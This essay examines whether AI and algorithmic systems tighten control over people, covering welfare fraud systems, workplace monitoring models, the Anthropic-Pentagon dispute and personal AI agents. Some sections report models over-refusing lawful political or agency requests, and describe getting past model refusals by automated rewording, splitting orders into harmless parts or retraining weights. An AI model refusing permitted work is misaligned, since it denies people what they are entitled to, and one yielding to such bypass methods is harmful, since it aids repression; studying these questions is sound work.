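In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) compared six American systems to find out why some support people and others control them. Dedyaev concludes that the most important factor is who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone.

Michigan put that burden on claimants. Its MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, looked for unemployment benefit fraud. It could accuse people and demand repayment plus a penalty without any official checking the case, and it falsely accused about 40,000 people. When the state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, it found no fraud in 93% of them. By Dedyaev's count, undoing the damage took nine years of legal and political action and a $20 million settlement, about $500 for each person falsely accused.

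Los Angeles County uses a model that combines data from several agencies to predict who may become homeless, and staff then offer those people help. If the model wrongly flags someone, the county pays for help that person did not need. The system cannot penalize anyone, so it cannot make people obey, but it holds much information about poor people that another office could misuse.

Dedyaev argues that automated government systems drift towards control because officials can count the money they save more easily than the crises they prevent. New York's labour department said publicly that it had prevented more than $36 billion of unemployment fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked it to. But this drift can be avoided. Washington State's legislature passed ordinary laws in 2018 and 2022 that strengthened a system for helping young people who leave foster care.

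The study's main conclusion is partly true by definition, because Dedyaev classifies a system as controlling when recipients bear the consequences of its errors. One person also coded all six cases, which Dedyaev had picked to illustrate different parts of the theory. The study uses "control" more broadly than Dahl does. MiDAS punished people who had done nothing wrong, so by the formula above it was a poor way to make them follow the rules. The finding that such a system is hard to stop is more useful, because one administrative decision was enough to start it.

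### Counting who turns up

Russia offers the best chance to measure how much control an automated office gains. In the autumn of 2025, draft offices in the Moscow, Ryazan, Mari El and Sakhalin regions reportedly sent only electronic summonses, while offices elsewhere still used paper. Researchers could compare the share of summoned men who reported in each group of regions, before and after the change. If attendance rose as soon as summonses became electronic, the new rule on delivery would have been enough to raise it. If it rose only in 2026, when border guards began to stop more men, the control would have come mainly from the exit ban. The defence ministry is unlikely to publish these figures during a war, but officials may leak them.

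Democracies could test whether AI gives government offices more power over claimants. An employment office could keep its existing rule that claimants must attend appointments, but have an AI model check the evidence for a randomly chosen half of them before stopping any payment. The office would tell both groups how the process worked, then record their attendance and any wrongful cuts for a year. If the claimants who had the extra check suffered fewer wrongful cuts and also attended more often, the AI's added accuracy would have given the office more control over them. If only the wrongful cuts fell, AI would have made the office fairer but not more powerful.

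## Whether software controls workers better than wages and supervisors do

Most adults deal with a benefit office only occasionally, but they follow an employer's instructions for much of their lives. Employers have long relied on supervisors who watch workers and on pay that workers are afraid to lose. Software can now do part of the supervisor's job, such as tracking a van, timing a phone call or deciding who works on Saturday. How much control the software gives employers depends partly on how it affects pay.

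### Extra pay for people nobody can watch

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explain why an employer might pay more than it needs to fill a job. If dismissed workers could immediately find an equally good job, they would lose nothing by being dismissed and would have no reason to work hard when nobody was watching. So the employer pays extra to make the job worth keeping. Other employers do the same, which pushes wages above the level at which everyone can find work. Dismissed workers then risk unemployment, so they have something to lose even when all employers pay the same.

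In their model a worker either works properly or shirks. The lowest wage at which working properly is worthwhile is

w = rV + e + (r + b)e/q.

- w is the yearly wage.
- V is the value of being unemployed, including benefits and the prospect of another job. Multiplying it by r turns it into a yearly sum, much as an interest rate turns savings into income.
- e is what a year's effort costs the worker, expressed in money.
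- r is the discount rate, or how much less the worker values money that comes a year later.
- b is the yearly rate at which people lose or leave jobs for ordinary reasons, such as moving house.
- q is the yearly rate at which the employer detects shirkers. It can be more than 1: at q = 0.5 a shirker lasts two years on average, and at q = 2 only six months.

The last term is the extra pay that makes dismissal a loss for the worker. Shirking saves the worker e a year but risks the job at rate q, so to deter shirking the job has to be worth at least e/q more than unemployment. Suppose e is 10,000, r is 0.05 and b is 0.15. At q = 0.5, the job must be worth 20,000 more than unemployment, which takes extra pay of (r + b) × 20,000 = 4,000 a year. At q = 2, the job must be worth only 5,000 more, and the extra pay falls to 1,000 a year.

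An employer that monitors workers better can therefore get the same obedience for less pay. In this model, as in the deterrence rule, an employer can replace a severe penalty with a more certain one. If every employer improved its monitoring, V would change too. Other jobs would pay less, but firms would hire more people at the lower wages, so unemployment would also fall. This would help some unemployed people and hurt those already in work.

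Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that employers never dismiss an honest worker for shirking, but software makes mistakes. Suppose it dismisses honest workers at a rate of f a year and shirkers at a rate of q. The extra pay then becomes

(r + b + f)e/(q − f).

At q = 2, a small error rate of f = 0.1 raises the extra pay from 1,000 to about 1,580. An error rate of f = 0.5 raises it to about 4,670, which is more than the employer paid before it improved its monitoring. Mistakes weaken an employer's control for the same reason they weaken a benefit office's, though an employer would have to make a great many mistakes to lose the whole saving.

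### Truck drivers' hours

Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review* that the United States has limited truckers' hours since the 1930s, and that drivers, employers and customers have got around the limits for just as long. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all large trucks to carry an electronic log, which connected to the engine and did not need AI. The limits stayed the same, so the change shows what better recording does without a stricter rule.

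The researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small firms, most of which had waited for the deadline, with eight large ones that had installed the logs years earlier. After the mandate, firms with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But they had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small firms did not fall and may have risen, although the government had expected the logs to prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

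Pay probably explains much of this. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile, even when software controls their hours. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving for 12 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour. If the log limits driving to 11 hours, the driver has to average 60 miles an hour to earn the same money.

The logs also worked better when the government acted on them. The worst hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to the researchers' own summary, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* The longer-term effect on safety is unclear. The government told Congress it could not confirm an improvement, partly because new hours rules and pandemic exemptions complicated the comparison, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*.

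Some drivers benefited from the monitoring. They told the government that the logs stopped dispatchers from pressuring them to break the hours rules, and that better records reduced mistakes in their pay. Paper logbooks had protected drivers who wanted to work beyond the legal limit, but had also let employers demand those extra hours.

Monitoring does not always lead drivers to replace one kind of bad driving with another. In *The Principal-Agent Problem and Employee Monitoring*, Mace studied a state-run vehicle-monitoring programme and found lower fuel, maintenance and accident costs, with no drop in performance or rise in absence. If those drivers earned salaries, they had less to gain from speeding than truckers paid by the mile.

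### Minibuses in Nairobi

Minibus owners in Nairobi usually set the driver a daily target. The driver hands over that amount and keeps any fares above it, while the owner pays for repairs. A driver can therefore earn more by taking a rough shortcut to avoid traffic, and the owner pays for any damage. Owners used to check on drivers by phoning them or occasionally posting observers along the route.

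For *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave a random half of the owners access to the data for six months. All the drivers knew about the trackers, so the difference between the two groups comes from what owners did with the information.

Owners who could see the monitoring data lowered the daily target by about 5%, and their drivers took fewer risks. Repair costs fell by roughly 45%, and profits rose almost 14% by the fourth month, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies*. The drivers earned as much as before but spent about 10% more hours on the road, in a job that often already took 14 hours a day.

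An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), estimates how monitoring affected drivers and owners. The job had been worth about $442 more to a driver than the next best option, and monitoring reduced this surplus by $31, or 7%. The owner gained about $41, roughly three-quarters of which came at the driver's expense, in time rather than money. Before the trackers, drivers had benefited from what owners couldn't see, just as workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model earn extra because nobody can watch them closely.

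Even so, 98% of drivers said they preferred working with the device. Honest drivers had struggled to convince suspicious owners that they were doing a good job, and the data gave them proof. The $31 estimate includes effort and risk but not the value of being trusted, so it may overstate what drivers lost. Few drivers lost their jobs during the experiment, as only 26 owners and drivers parted ways.

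The same researchers, Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley (2026), later tested an incentive scheme for safer driving on 203 Kenyan minibuses. In *Safer Driving for a Price*, they report that drivers cut speeding by 29% and harsh braking by 13%, with little sign that they drove worse at other times or places. The improvements faded quickly, as obedience to new Chinese surveillance did. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of incentive structures on driver behaviour and urban road safety*, report that in a small pilot with 50 minibuses in Addis Ababa, publishing safety scores improved driving modestly and financial penalties improved it less.

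Closer supervision can also raise revenue without trackers. Jackson and Schneider (2013), in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, studied a car-repair firm that gave mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20% higher during the experiment. The Kenyan trackers may have helped owners so much because the owners had been able to observe so little before.

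### Monitoring, performance and stress

Most work is harder to track than driving a truck or minibus. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 samples of people doing many kinds of work, including laboratory tasks, in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*. They measured each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

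| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Behaviour that harms the employer, such as wasting its resources | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress. But the effects on well-being are all harmful, and monitoring doesn't seem to improve performance on average. Performance targets may make the harm worse. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies understate the effects in real workplaces, because students who put pegs in a box for five minutes don't risk losing a job.

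An average near zero can result from successes and failures that cancel out. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) found that monitored employees in China performed better, but they surveyed only 223 people and did not assign the monitoring at random.

The finding on performance is also weaker evidence against control than it looks. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer with better monitoring gets the same work for less pay, so its gain would show up in the wage bill and not in performance. Pay was not one of the four outcomes in the meta-analysis.

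### How common it is

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. A summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of managers in the United States worked at firms that used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include a program that draws up the weekly rota, with or without AI. Only 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance, while 23% used it to reward good performance.

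Workers report much less use of such software. In an EU survey from 2024 and 2025, 37% said that software automatically tracked their hours, 24% that it set their schedules and 21% that it assigned their tasks. Only 2% were subject to strong forms of every main type of monitoring and management by software, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). Eurofound's *A new world of work* gives even lower figures, with 17% of European workers saying a program monitored their performance to a large or some extent and 10% saying one determined when they worked.

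Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found in the EU survey that workers managed by software had less autonomy, more difficulty taking breaks and more stress than other workers, especially where the software directed their tasks and set their pace. Employers may have introduced the software first in jobs that were already stressful, so it may not have caused all of these differences.

Supervisors do not always control the software either. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought it improved their decisions, but 27% of those who used it said they could not follow its logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for wrong decisions. A supervisor who passes on a warning they cannot explain has less discretion than before, even though the worker still hears it from a person.

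### Pay and dismissal by app

On many delivery and ride-hailing platforms, an app offers each job at a price, records how the worker does it and can suspend the worker's account. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer has to dismiss shirkers, because a worker whose pay had merely been cut would shirk again. A platform can punish more mildly, by offering someone worse jobs for an afternoon and restoring the better ones that evening. This penalty, like switching off a Ugandan solar panel remotely, costs almost nothing to apply, so the platform can apply it every time a worker shirks.

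A platform can also learn from its offers how little each person will accept. If one courier regularly takes jobs at 4 and another refuses anything under 6, software could offer them different pay for the same trip. As with a lender's personal prices, this would be control only if the platform used the better offers to get people to work at times or in places they would otherwise refuse.

Automated dismissal is harder to contest than a supervisor's decision. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found the review little more than symbolic.

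GIZ's *Engineered Precarities* (2026) describes similar pressures on content moderators and data workers, some of whom label the examples that AI models learn from. Software can monitor and evaluate these workers and affect their pay and workload, and the report links such software to harsh discipline and uncertainty. The report draws on more than 35 expert interviews, which can show what happens to these workers but not how often.

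Workers look for ways around such systems. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), which draws on 37 interviews with platform managers, raises the possibility that this resistance makes the systems stronger. For example, if couriers discover that refusing orders together raises the price, the platform can watch how they do it and change the rule. Avoiding the software altogether may work better while people still have that choice. Houeix (2026), who helped develop digital payments for taxis in Senegal, notes that the record these payments leave may discourage people from adopting them.

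### When AI can also do the job

So far most of this software has measured simple things, such as hours, speed and location. It could not measure how carefully an accountant had thought about a tax return. An AI model that could prepare the return could probably also check the accountant's version and estimate how long the work should have taken. AI may therefore become able to replace office workers and to monitor them closely at about the same time.

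Replacement would also change what dismissal costs. Shapiro and Stiglitz work out V from the rest of the labour market, which turns the wage condition into

w = B + e + (a + b + r)e/q,

where B is the yearly unemployment benefit and a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. Keep e at 10,000, b at 0.15 and r at 0.05, and let q be 2. If finding a job takes six months on average, a is 2 and the last term is 11,000. If AI takes so many jobs that finding another takes two years, a falls to 0.5 and the last term to 3,500. Employers could pay 7,500 less for the same obedience without watching anyone more closely, because workers would be so afraid of losing their jobs.

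A second effect works against this one, because people who expect AI to take their job next year anyway have less reason to protect it. If b rises from 0.15 to 0.65, so that jobs last about a year and a half on average, the last term goes back up from 3,500 to 6,000. An employer that openly planned to replace its staff might find them hard to control in the meantime, however good its monitoring.

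Governments could weaken employers' control by raising B, since better benefits make dismissal less frightening, though people would then depend more on the government.

Once AI did the whole job, the employer would no longer need the worker's obedience, and the dismissed worker would be worse off but out of that employer's control. So AI could tighten employers' control most while it can do enough of the work to make a threat of replacement believable, but employers still need people for the rest. Some people worry that rulers could likewise stop needing their citizens, though a company can get rid of its workers far more easily than a state can get rid of its people.

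### A trial that varies pay and monitoring

A large employer, such as a company with several call centres, could test whether AI replaces wages as a means of control. It would raise pay by 5% for a random half of its new staff. In a second random draw from the same staff, it would pick half to have every call reviewed by AI, while supervisors sampled a few calls from the rest. Some staff would get both changes and some neither. For two years, researchers would record how well staff did both the work that the AI scored and the work it didn't, along with stress, resignations and mistaken warnings.

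If the closely monitored staff on ordinary pay did as well on both kinds of work as the better-paid staff under ordinary supervisors, the software would be controlling workers as well as higher wages do. If they improved only on what the AI scored, the result would be the same as with the truckers. The trial should also run in a town with few other jobs, to give some idea of what would happen after AI had taken many of them. If people there worked just as hard without higher pay or closer monitoring, fear of unemployment would be controlling them more than the software was.

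## Whether AI systems would carry out orders that people refuse

An employer can usually replace a worker who refuses an instruction, but a ruler facing a crowd has only the soldiers and police already on the street. The argument that AI would free rulers from needing other people assumes that people sometimes refuse orders at such moments and that AI systems would not.

### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

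On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched around the centre of Leipzig, in East Germany. Roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting for them, and hospitals had prepared for casualties, but nobody opened fire. In *The Collapse* (2014), the historian Mary Elise Sarotte gives much of the credit to local officials, who faced a far larger crowd than they had expected. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting Party head, phoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back. The marchers kept coming, and Hackenberg told his forces to hold back unless someone attacked them. By the time Krenz called, it was too late to stop the march.

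Some militiamen had refused to take part, and officials couldn't be sure what the rest would do. No order to shoot into the crowd came that evening, so nobody had to refuse one. The officials' doubt about the men may have helped the crowd as much as an open mutiny would have. Obedient machines would have removed that doubt, although Hackenberg might still have worried about being blamed for a massacre.

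In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. China's leaders replaced him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. In early June soldiers from his army and several others forced their way to the centre of the city, killing at least several hundred people.

Xu refused alone, about two weeks before the killing, so his superiors had time to replace him. In Leipzig many people hesitated at once, and their leaders had only a few hours. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that refusal protects people best when it is widespread and leaves no time to find replacements.

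### Anthropic's two limits

A company that supplies an army with AI can refuse too. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

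In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI had made possible. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

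Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei didn't, he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for products that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. He also threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

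### The government's case

The government's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, though he thought the law on advanced AI was out of date.

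The limits were also hard to apply. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said many uses fell into a grey area and the Pentagon could not negotiate over each one. According to the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, Anthropic had said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Even a short call could take too long during a missile attack.

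Officials also feared hidden limits, because nobody can fully inspect a large model and a supplier might train a new version to refuse something the military needed. In a small precedent in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

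The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. According to WFMD, a spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that existing policy was sufficient and that the dispute was mostly about "personalities and politics".

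These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons for the broader restrictions the government then imposed. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

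### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under the narrower defence law was unlawful. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its criticism. By then the government had largely given up its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after deployment, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model that nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company. Lin noted that on 4 March, just after the designation, the official who had written the case for it told Amodei in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here". She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers.

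The other designation, under a law that covers purchasing across the federal government, went straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job and that he had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

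The appeals ruling does not overturn Lin's, because it concerns a different decision under a different law. It may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

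### How much a supplier can stop

The dispute shows that a supplier, like a human enforcer, can refuse orders even under heavy pressure. By Dahl's measure, the government's threats gave it little power over Anthropic, which kept both limits. The threats may work better on companies that watched what happened. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company now argues the appeals ruling leaves others open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

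Competition had weakened Anthropic's position before the government punished it. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for Pentagon work, and an official told Axios that one of them had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard.

An unlawful order that needs several commanders fails if any of them refuses. With interchangeable suppliers it is the other way round, because the government needs only one to agree. If each of n suppliers independently refuses with probability q, the chance that at least one agrees is

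1 − qⁿ.

If each supplier's AI has a 50% chance of refusing an order, a government with one supplier gets the order carried out half the time, and a government with four gets it carried out about 94% of the time. This complicates Forethought's advice that armies should buy AI from several companies. The advice works if an order needs all of their systems, such as one company's drones and another's communications. If any one system could carry out the order alone, having more suppliers makes each refusal matter less.

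Suppliers are not yet fully interchangeable. The same official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. The ban allowed six months for the change. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April. A company with the best model may therefore keep some bargaining power even while the government is punishing it.

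The replacement, OpenAI, reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February that, at least on paper, also restricted domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press later published.

Anthropic's refusal is limited evidence that AI systems would refuse orders. The company is not known to have received an order to spy on Americans en masse, so it was refusing permission for future uses rather than disobeying a command. Anthropic also made that decision, not Claude. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, only the model or the people using it could have refused.

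### What models do when asked

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT with 110 surveillance requests between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 73 of them (66%). It helped with 33 of the 55 requests in plain language and 40 of the 55 worded to get around its safeguards. The rate varied by type of request, from 8 of 18 for disinformation and censorship to 11 of 12 for systems that combined several kinds of surveillance.

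These figures are evidence against the idea that today's safeguards would reliably stop someone from building tools of repression. But the test was small. Hussain chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the rates describe only that set, and some of the requests could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job. One person judged the answers, the main rates come from a single attempt at each request, and OpenAI does not disclose exactly which version of the model was answering. The test also measured something less than obedience to an order, because ChatGPT only gave advice, much of which was probably available elsewhere, and did not watch or arrest anybody.

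Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested a different danger, that models might refuse to help citizens rather than rulers. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. The requests came in matching versions that differed only in where the activity took place. The table shows how often four Chinese-developed and four US-developed models refused them in English.

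| Setting | Chinese-developed models | US-developed models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese-developed models also refused more often when a request involved organising people than when it only expressed an opinion. Even when the request supported the government, the refusal rate rose from about 24% for opinions to 54% for organising. China's human censors have long made a similar distinction, because people who can organise a rally for the government can also organise one against it.

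Such a model could help a ruler by refusing to help citizens with petitions, so that no official would have to stop them one by one. But the study can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, which might come from the training data or from general caution about sensitive subjects. The US-developed models also refused more about China. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, they found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models (p = 0.243).

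Several Chinese-developed models refused a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian politics about as often as any model tested, though their refusals were easier to overcome.

### Asking again

Liu and colleagues used software to reword requests that the Chinese-developed models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts at each. The models eventually complied in 74.5% of cases, although these results are preliminary. Rewording worked much less often on Claude and Google's Gemini.

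This is a serious weakness if a government is the one asking. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order 99% of the time, and each new wording gives it an independent chance to comply. After 64 attempts, the chance that it has complied at least once is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%.

In practice the attempts would not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a ruler's technicians could test wordings on a private copy of the model until one worked, then use it on every other copy. A fresh copy has no record of earlier attempts, whereas a general who has refused an order remembers it and may warn his colleagues.

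A government that holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could also retrain it to stop refusing. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can make both methods harder. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring demonstrations. Anthropic could not have caught the Pentagon this way, because it could not see what the military was doing. Few armies would let a foreign or hostile supplier watch their work, so this safeguard is weakest where the orders could do the most harm.

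### Obeying the law or the owner

If developers could make refusals reliable, they would still have to decide what the AI should refuse. A model that obeys the law instead of its owner might be safer, but someone would have to interpret the law. Under the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard, the Pentagon would usually decide what is lawful, at least until a court ruled otherwise.

An AI that followed only lawful orders would sometimes have to guess which orders were lawful, because courts can take years to decide. To refuse the government's emergency orders in February 2022, a Canadian bank's AI would have had to predict that judges would later find the emergency unlawful, in a ruling that the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed almost four years later. The law can also require repression. Russian law bans people from leaving the country after a draft summons, so a law-abiding AI at the airport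 would enforce the ban more consistently than the border guards do.

AI that obeys its owner has advantages as long as the owner answers to voters. People know whom to blame for what it does, and a private company can't overrule an elected government. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company is well placed to write the rules alone. But if the owner is trying to seize power, that obedience makes the AI dangerous.

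It might be better for weapons and police systems to obey their owners, with a short public list of exceptions. A legislature could require, for example, that no armed machine fire on an unarmed crowd and that no AI system help detain members of parliament, whatever legal authority an official claims. Such a machine would only have to recognise what it was being told to do, without settling a constitutional dispute, though recognising an order can also be hard if someone divides it into harmless-looking parts.

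A machine's wrongful refusal is also easier to correct than a wrongful shooting, because people can still do the job if the state has kept enough of them, whereas nobody can undo the deaths. The strongest objection is that an enemy could exploit the list, perhaps by hiding soldiers in a crowd, so the exceptions would suit policing at home better than war abroad. A government that wanted to abuse its machines could also repeal the list, but it would have to do so in public or risk someone revealing the change.

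### Testing officers and machines together

Researchers could compare AI systems with the people they might replace by giving officers and AI agents the same hundred orders in a simulated command centre. Some orders would be clearly lawful, some clearly unlawful and some disputed. The researchers would count the unlawful orders each group carried out and the lawful ones it refused. The test should include officers because an AI system that carried out some unlawful orders could still refuse more of them than people do.

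A second team would then have a week to make both groups comply. It could reword orders, divide them into smaller tasks, replace officers who refused and retrain the AI. If the AI still refused at least as many of the unlawful orders as the officers did, the claim that machines obey where people refuse would be false for that system. If the AI refused on the first day but complied by the seventh, its refusal might have stopped an official like Hackenberg, who had only a few hours to act, but not a government like China's, which had two weeks to prepare.

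## Whether law, competition or people's own AI would let them escape

Most people who want to escape someone's control are dealing with a landlord, a lender or a benefit office. They need to understand a contract, win an appeal or find someone else to deal with, not to have soldiers or machines refuse orders. AI could help with all of these needs, and if everyone had such help, it might reduce control over people more than it increased it.

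### The case that AI would loosen control

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them is expensive. Krier thinks these transaction costs are the main reason governments impose blunt rules on everybody instead.

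He expects AI agents to remove most of the cost. Each person would have an agent that knew their preferences and bargained for them, and legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, likewise imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives". Even Forethought, which warned that AI could help a small group seize power, thinks AI could soon make it much easier for groups to coordinate and hold each other to account.

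Cheap assistance of this kind could have greatly helped people wronged by automated decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an assistant with access to a claimant's bank statements could have worked out what they earned each fortnight and shown that the debt came from averaging their annual income. Agents could also protect borrowers from lenders who charge desperate people more, by asking every lender for an offer at once.

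Faster job searches would weaken employers too. In the example based on Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer had to pay 11,000 a year extra to deter shirking when unemployed people took six months to find work. If agents cut the search to three months, the job-finding rate would double from 2 to 4 a year, and the extra pay would rise to

(4 + 0.15 + 0.05) × 10,000 / 2 = 21,000.

But this assumes that the agents shorten the search. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that AI has made it trivial to send customised CVs in bulk, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. If every agent applied for every vacancy, employers would have more applications to read, but there would be no more jobs.

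### When there is nobody else to deal with

Agents can make alternatives easier to find, but they can't create them. No agent could find a second office that issues passports. An agent could ask every bank in Europe to take the sanctioned judge Beti Hohler as a customer, but many would still turn her down for fear of the United States.

Krier concedes that a government can break its own bargains, because no higher authority can enforce them. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make this more damaging for politicians, which is plausible in a country with independent courts. The AI agents he proposes would also have to obey the law, so in Russia they would refuse to help a man leave the country after a draft summons. His argument is therefore much stronger against companies than against governments.

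Even a voluntary bargain with a company can be a form of control. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits and offers a lower premium if the customer's own agent will discourage sugary purchases. Krier presents this as a more precise alternative to a sugar tax. But the insurer would be watching people and paying them to change their behaviour, and a poor family might not be able to afford the higher premium for keeping its habits private. Krier recognises the general problem, noting that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash.

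Another reader of the Cosmos Institute blog, which published Krier's essay, objected that a world of contracts might still favour the rich because they would have better agents. The essay compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests that governments could pay for basic agents as they pay for public defenders. The comparison is weak because a company can buy more computing power and have its agents work on a case for longer, whereas a second phone is of little use to anyone.

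Corrigan Peters, in *Are we minutes away from an AI-led Global Political Technocracy?*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, calls technology a tool that "will indiscriminately strengthen its wielder", whether that is the market or the political elite. If so, giving everyone an AI agent does not guarantee that the weaker side will become stronger relative to its opponent. The weaker side should gain most where a neutral third party decides the dispute. For example, a benefit claimant whose payslips support the claim can win without a better agent than the benefit office's if a tribunal will read the payslips.

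### Assistants that refuse to help people break rules

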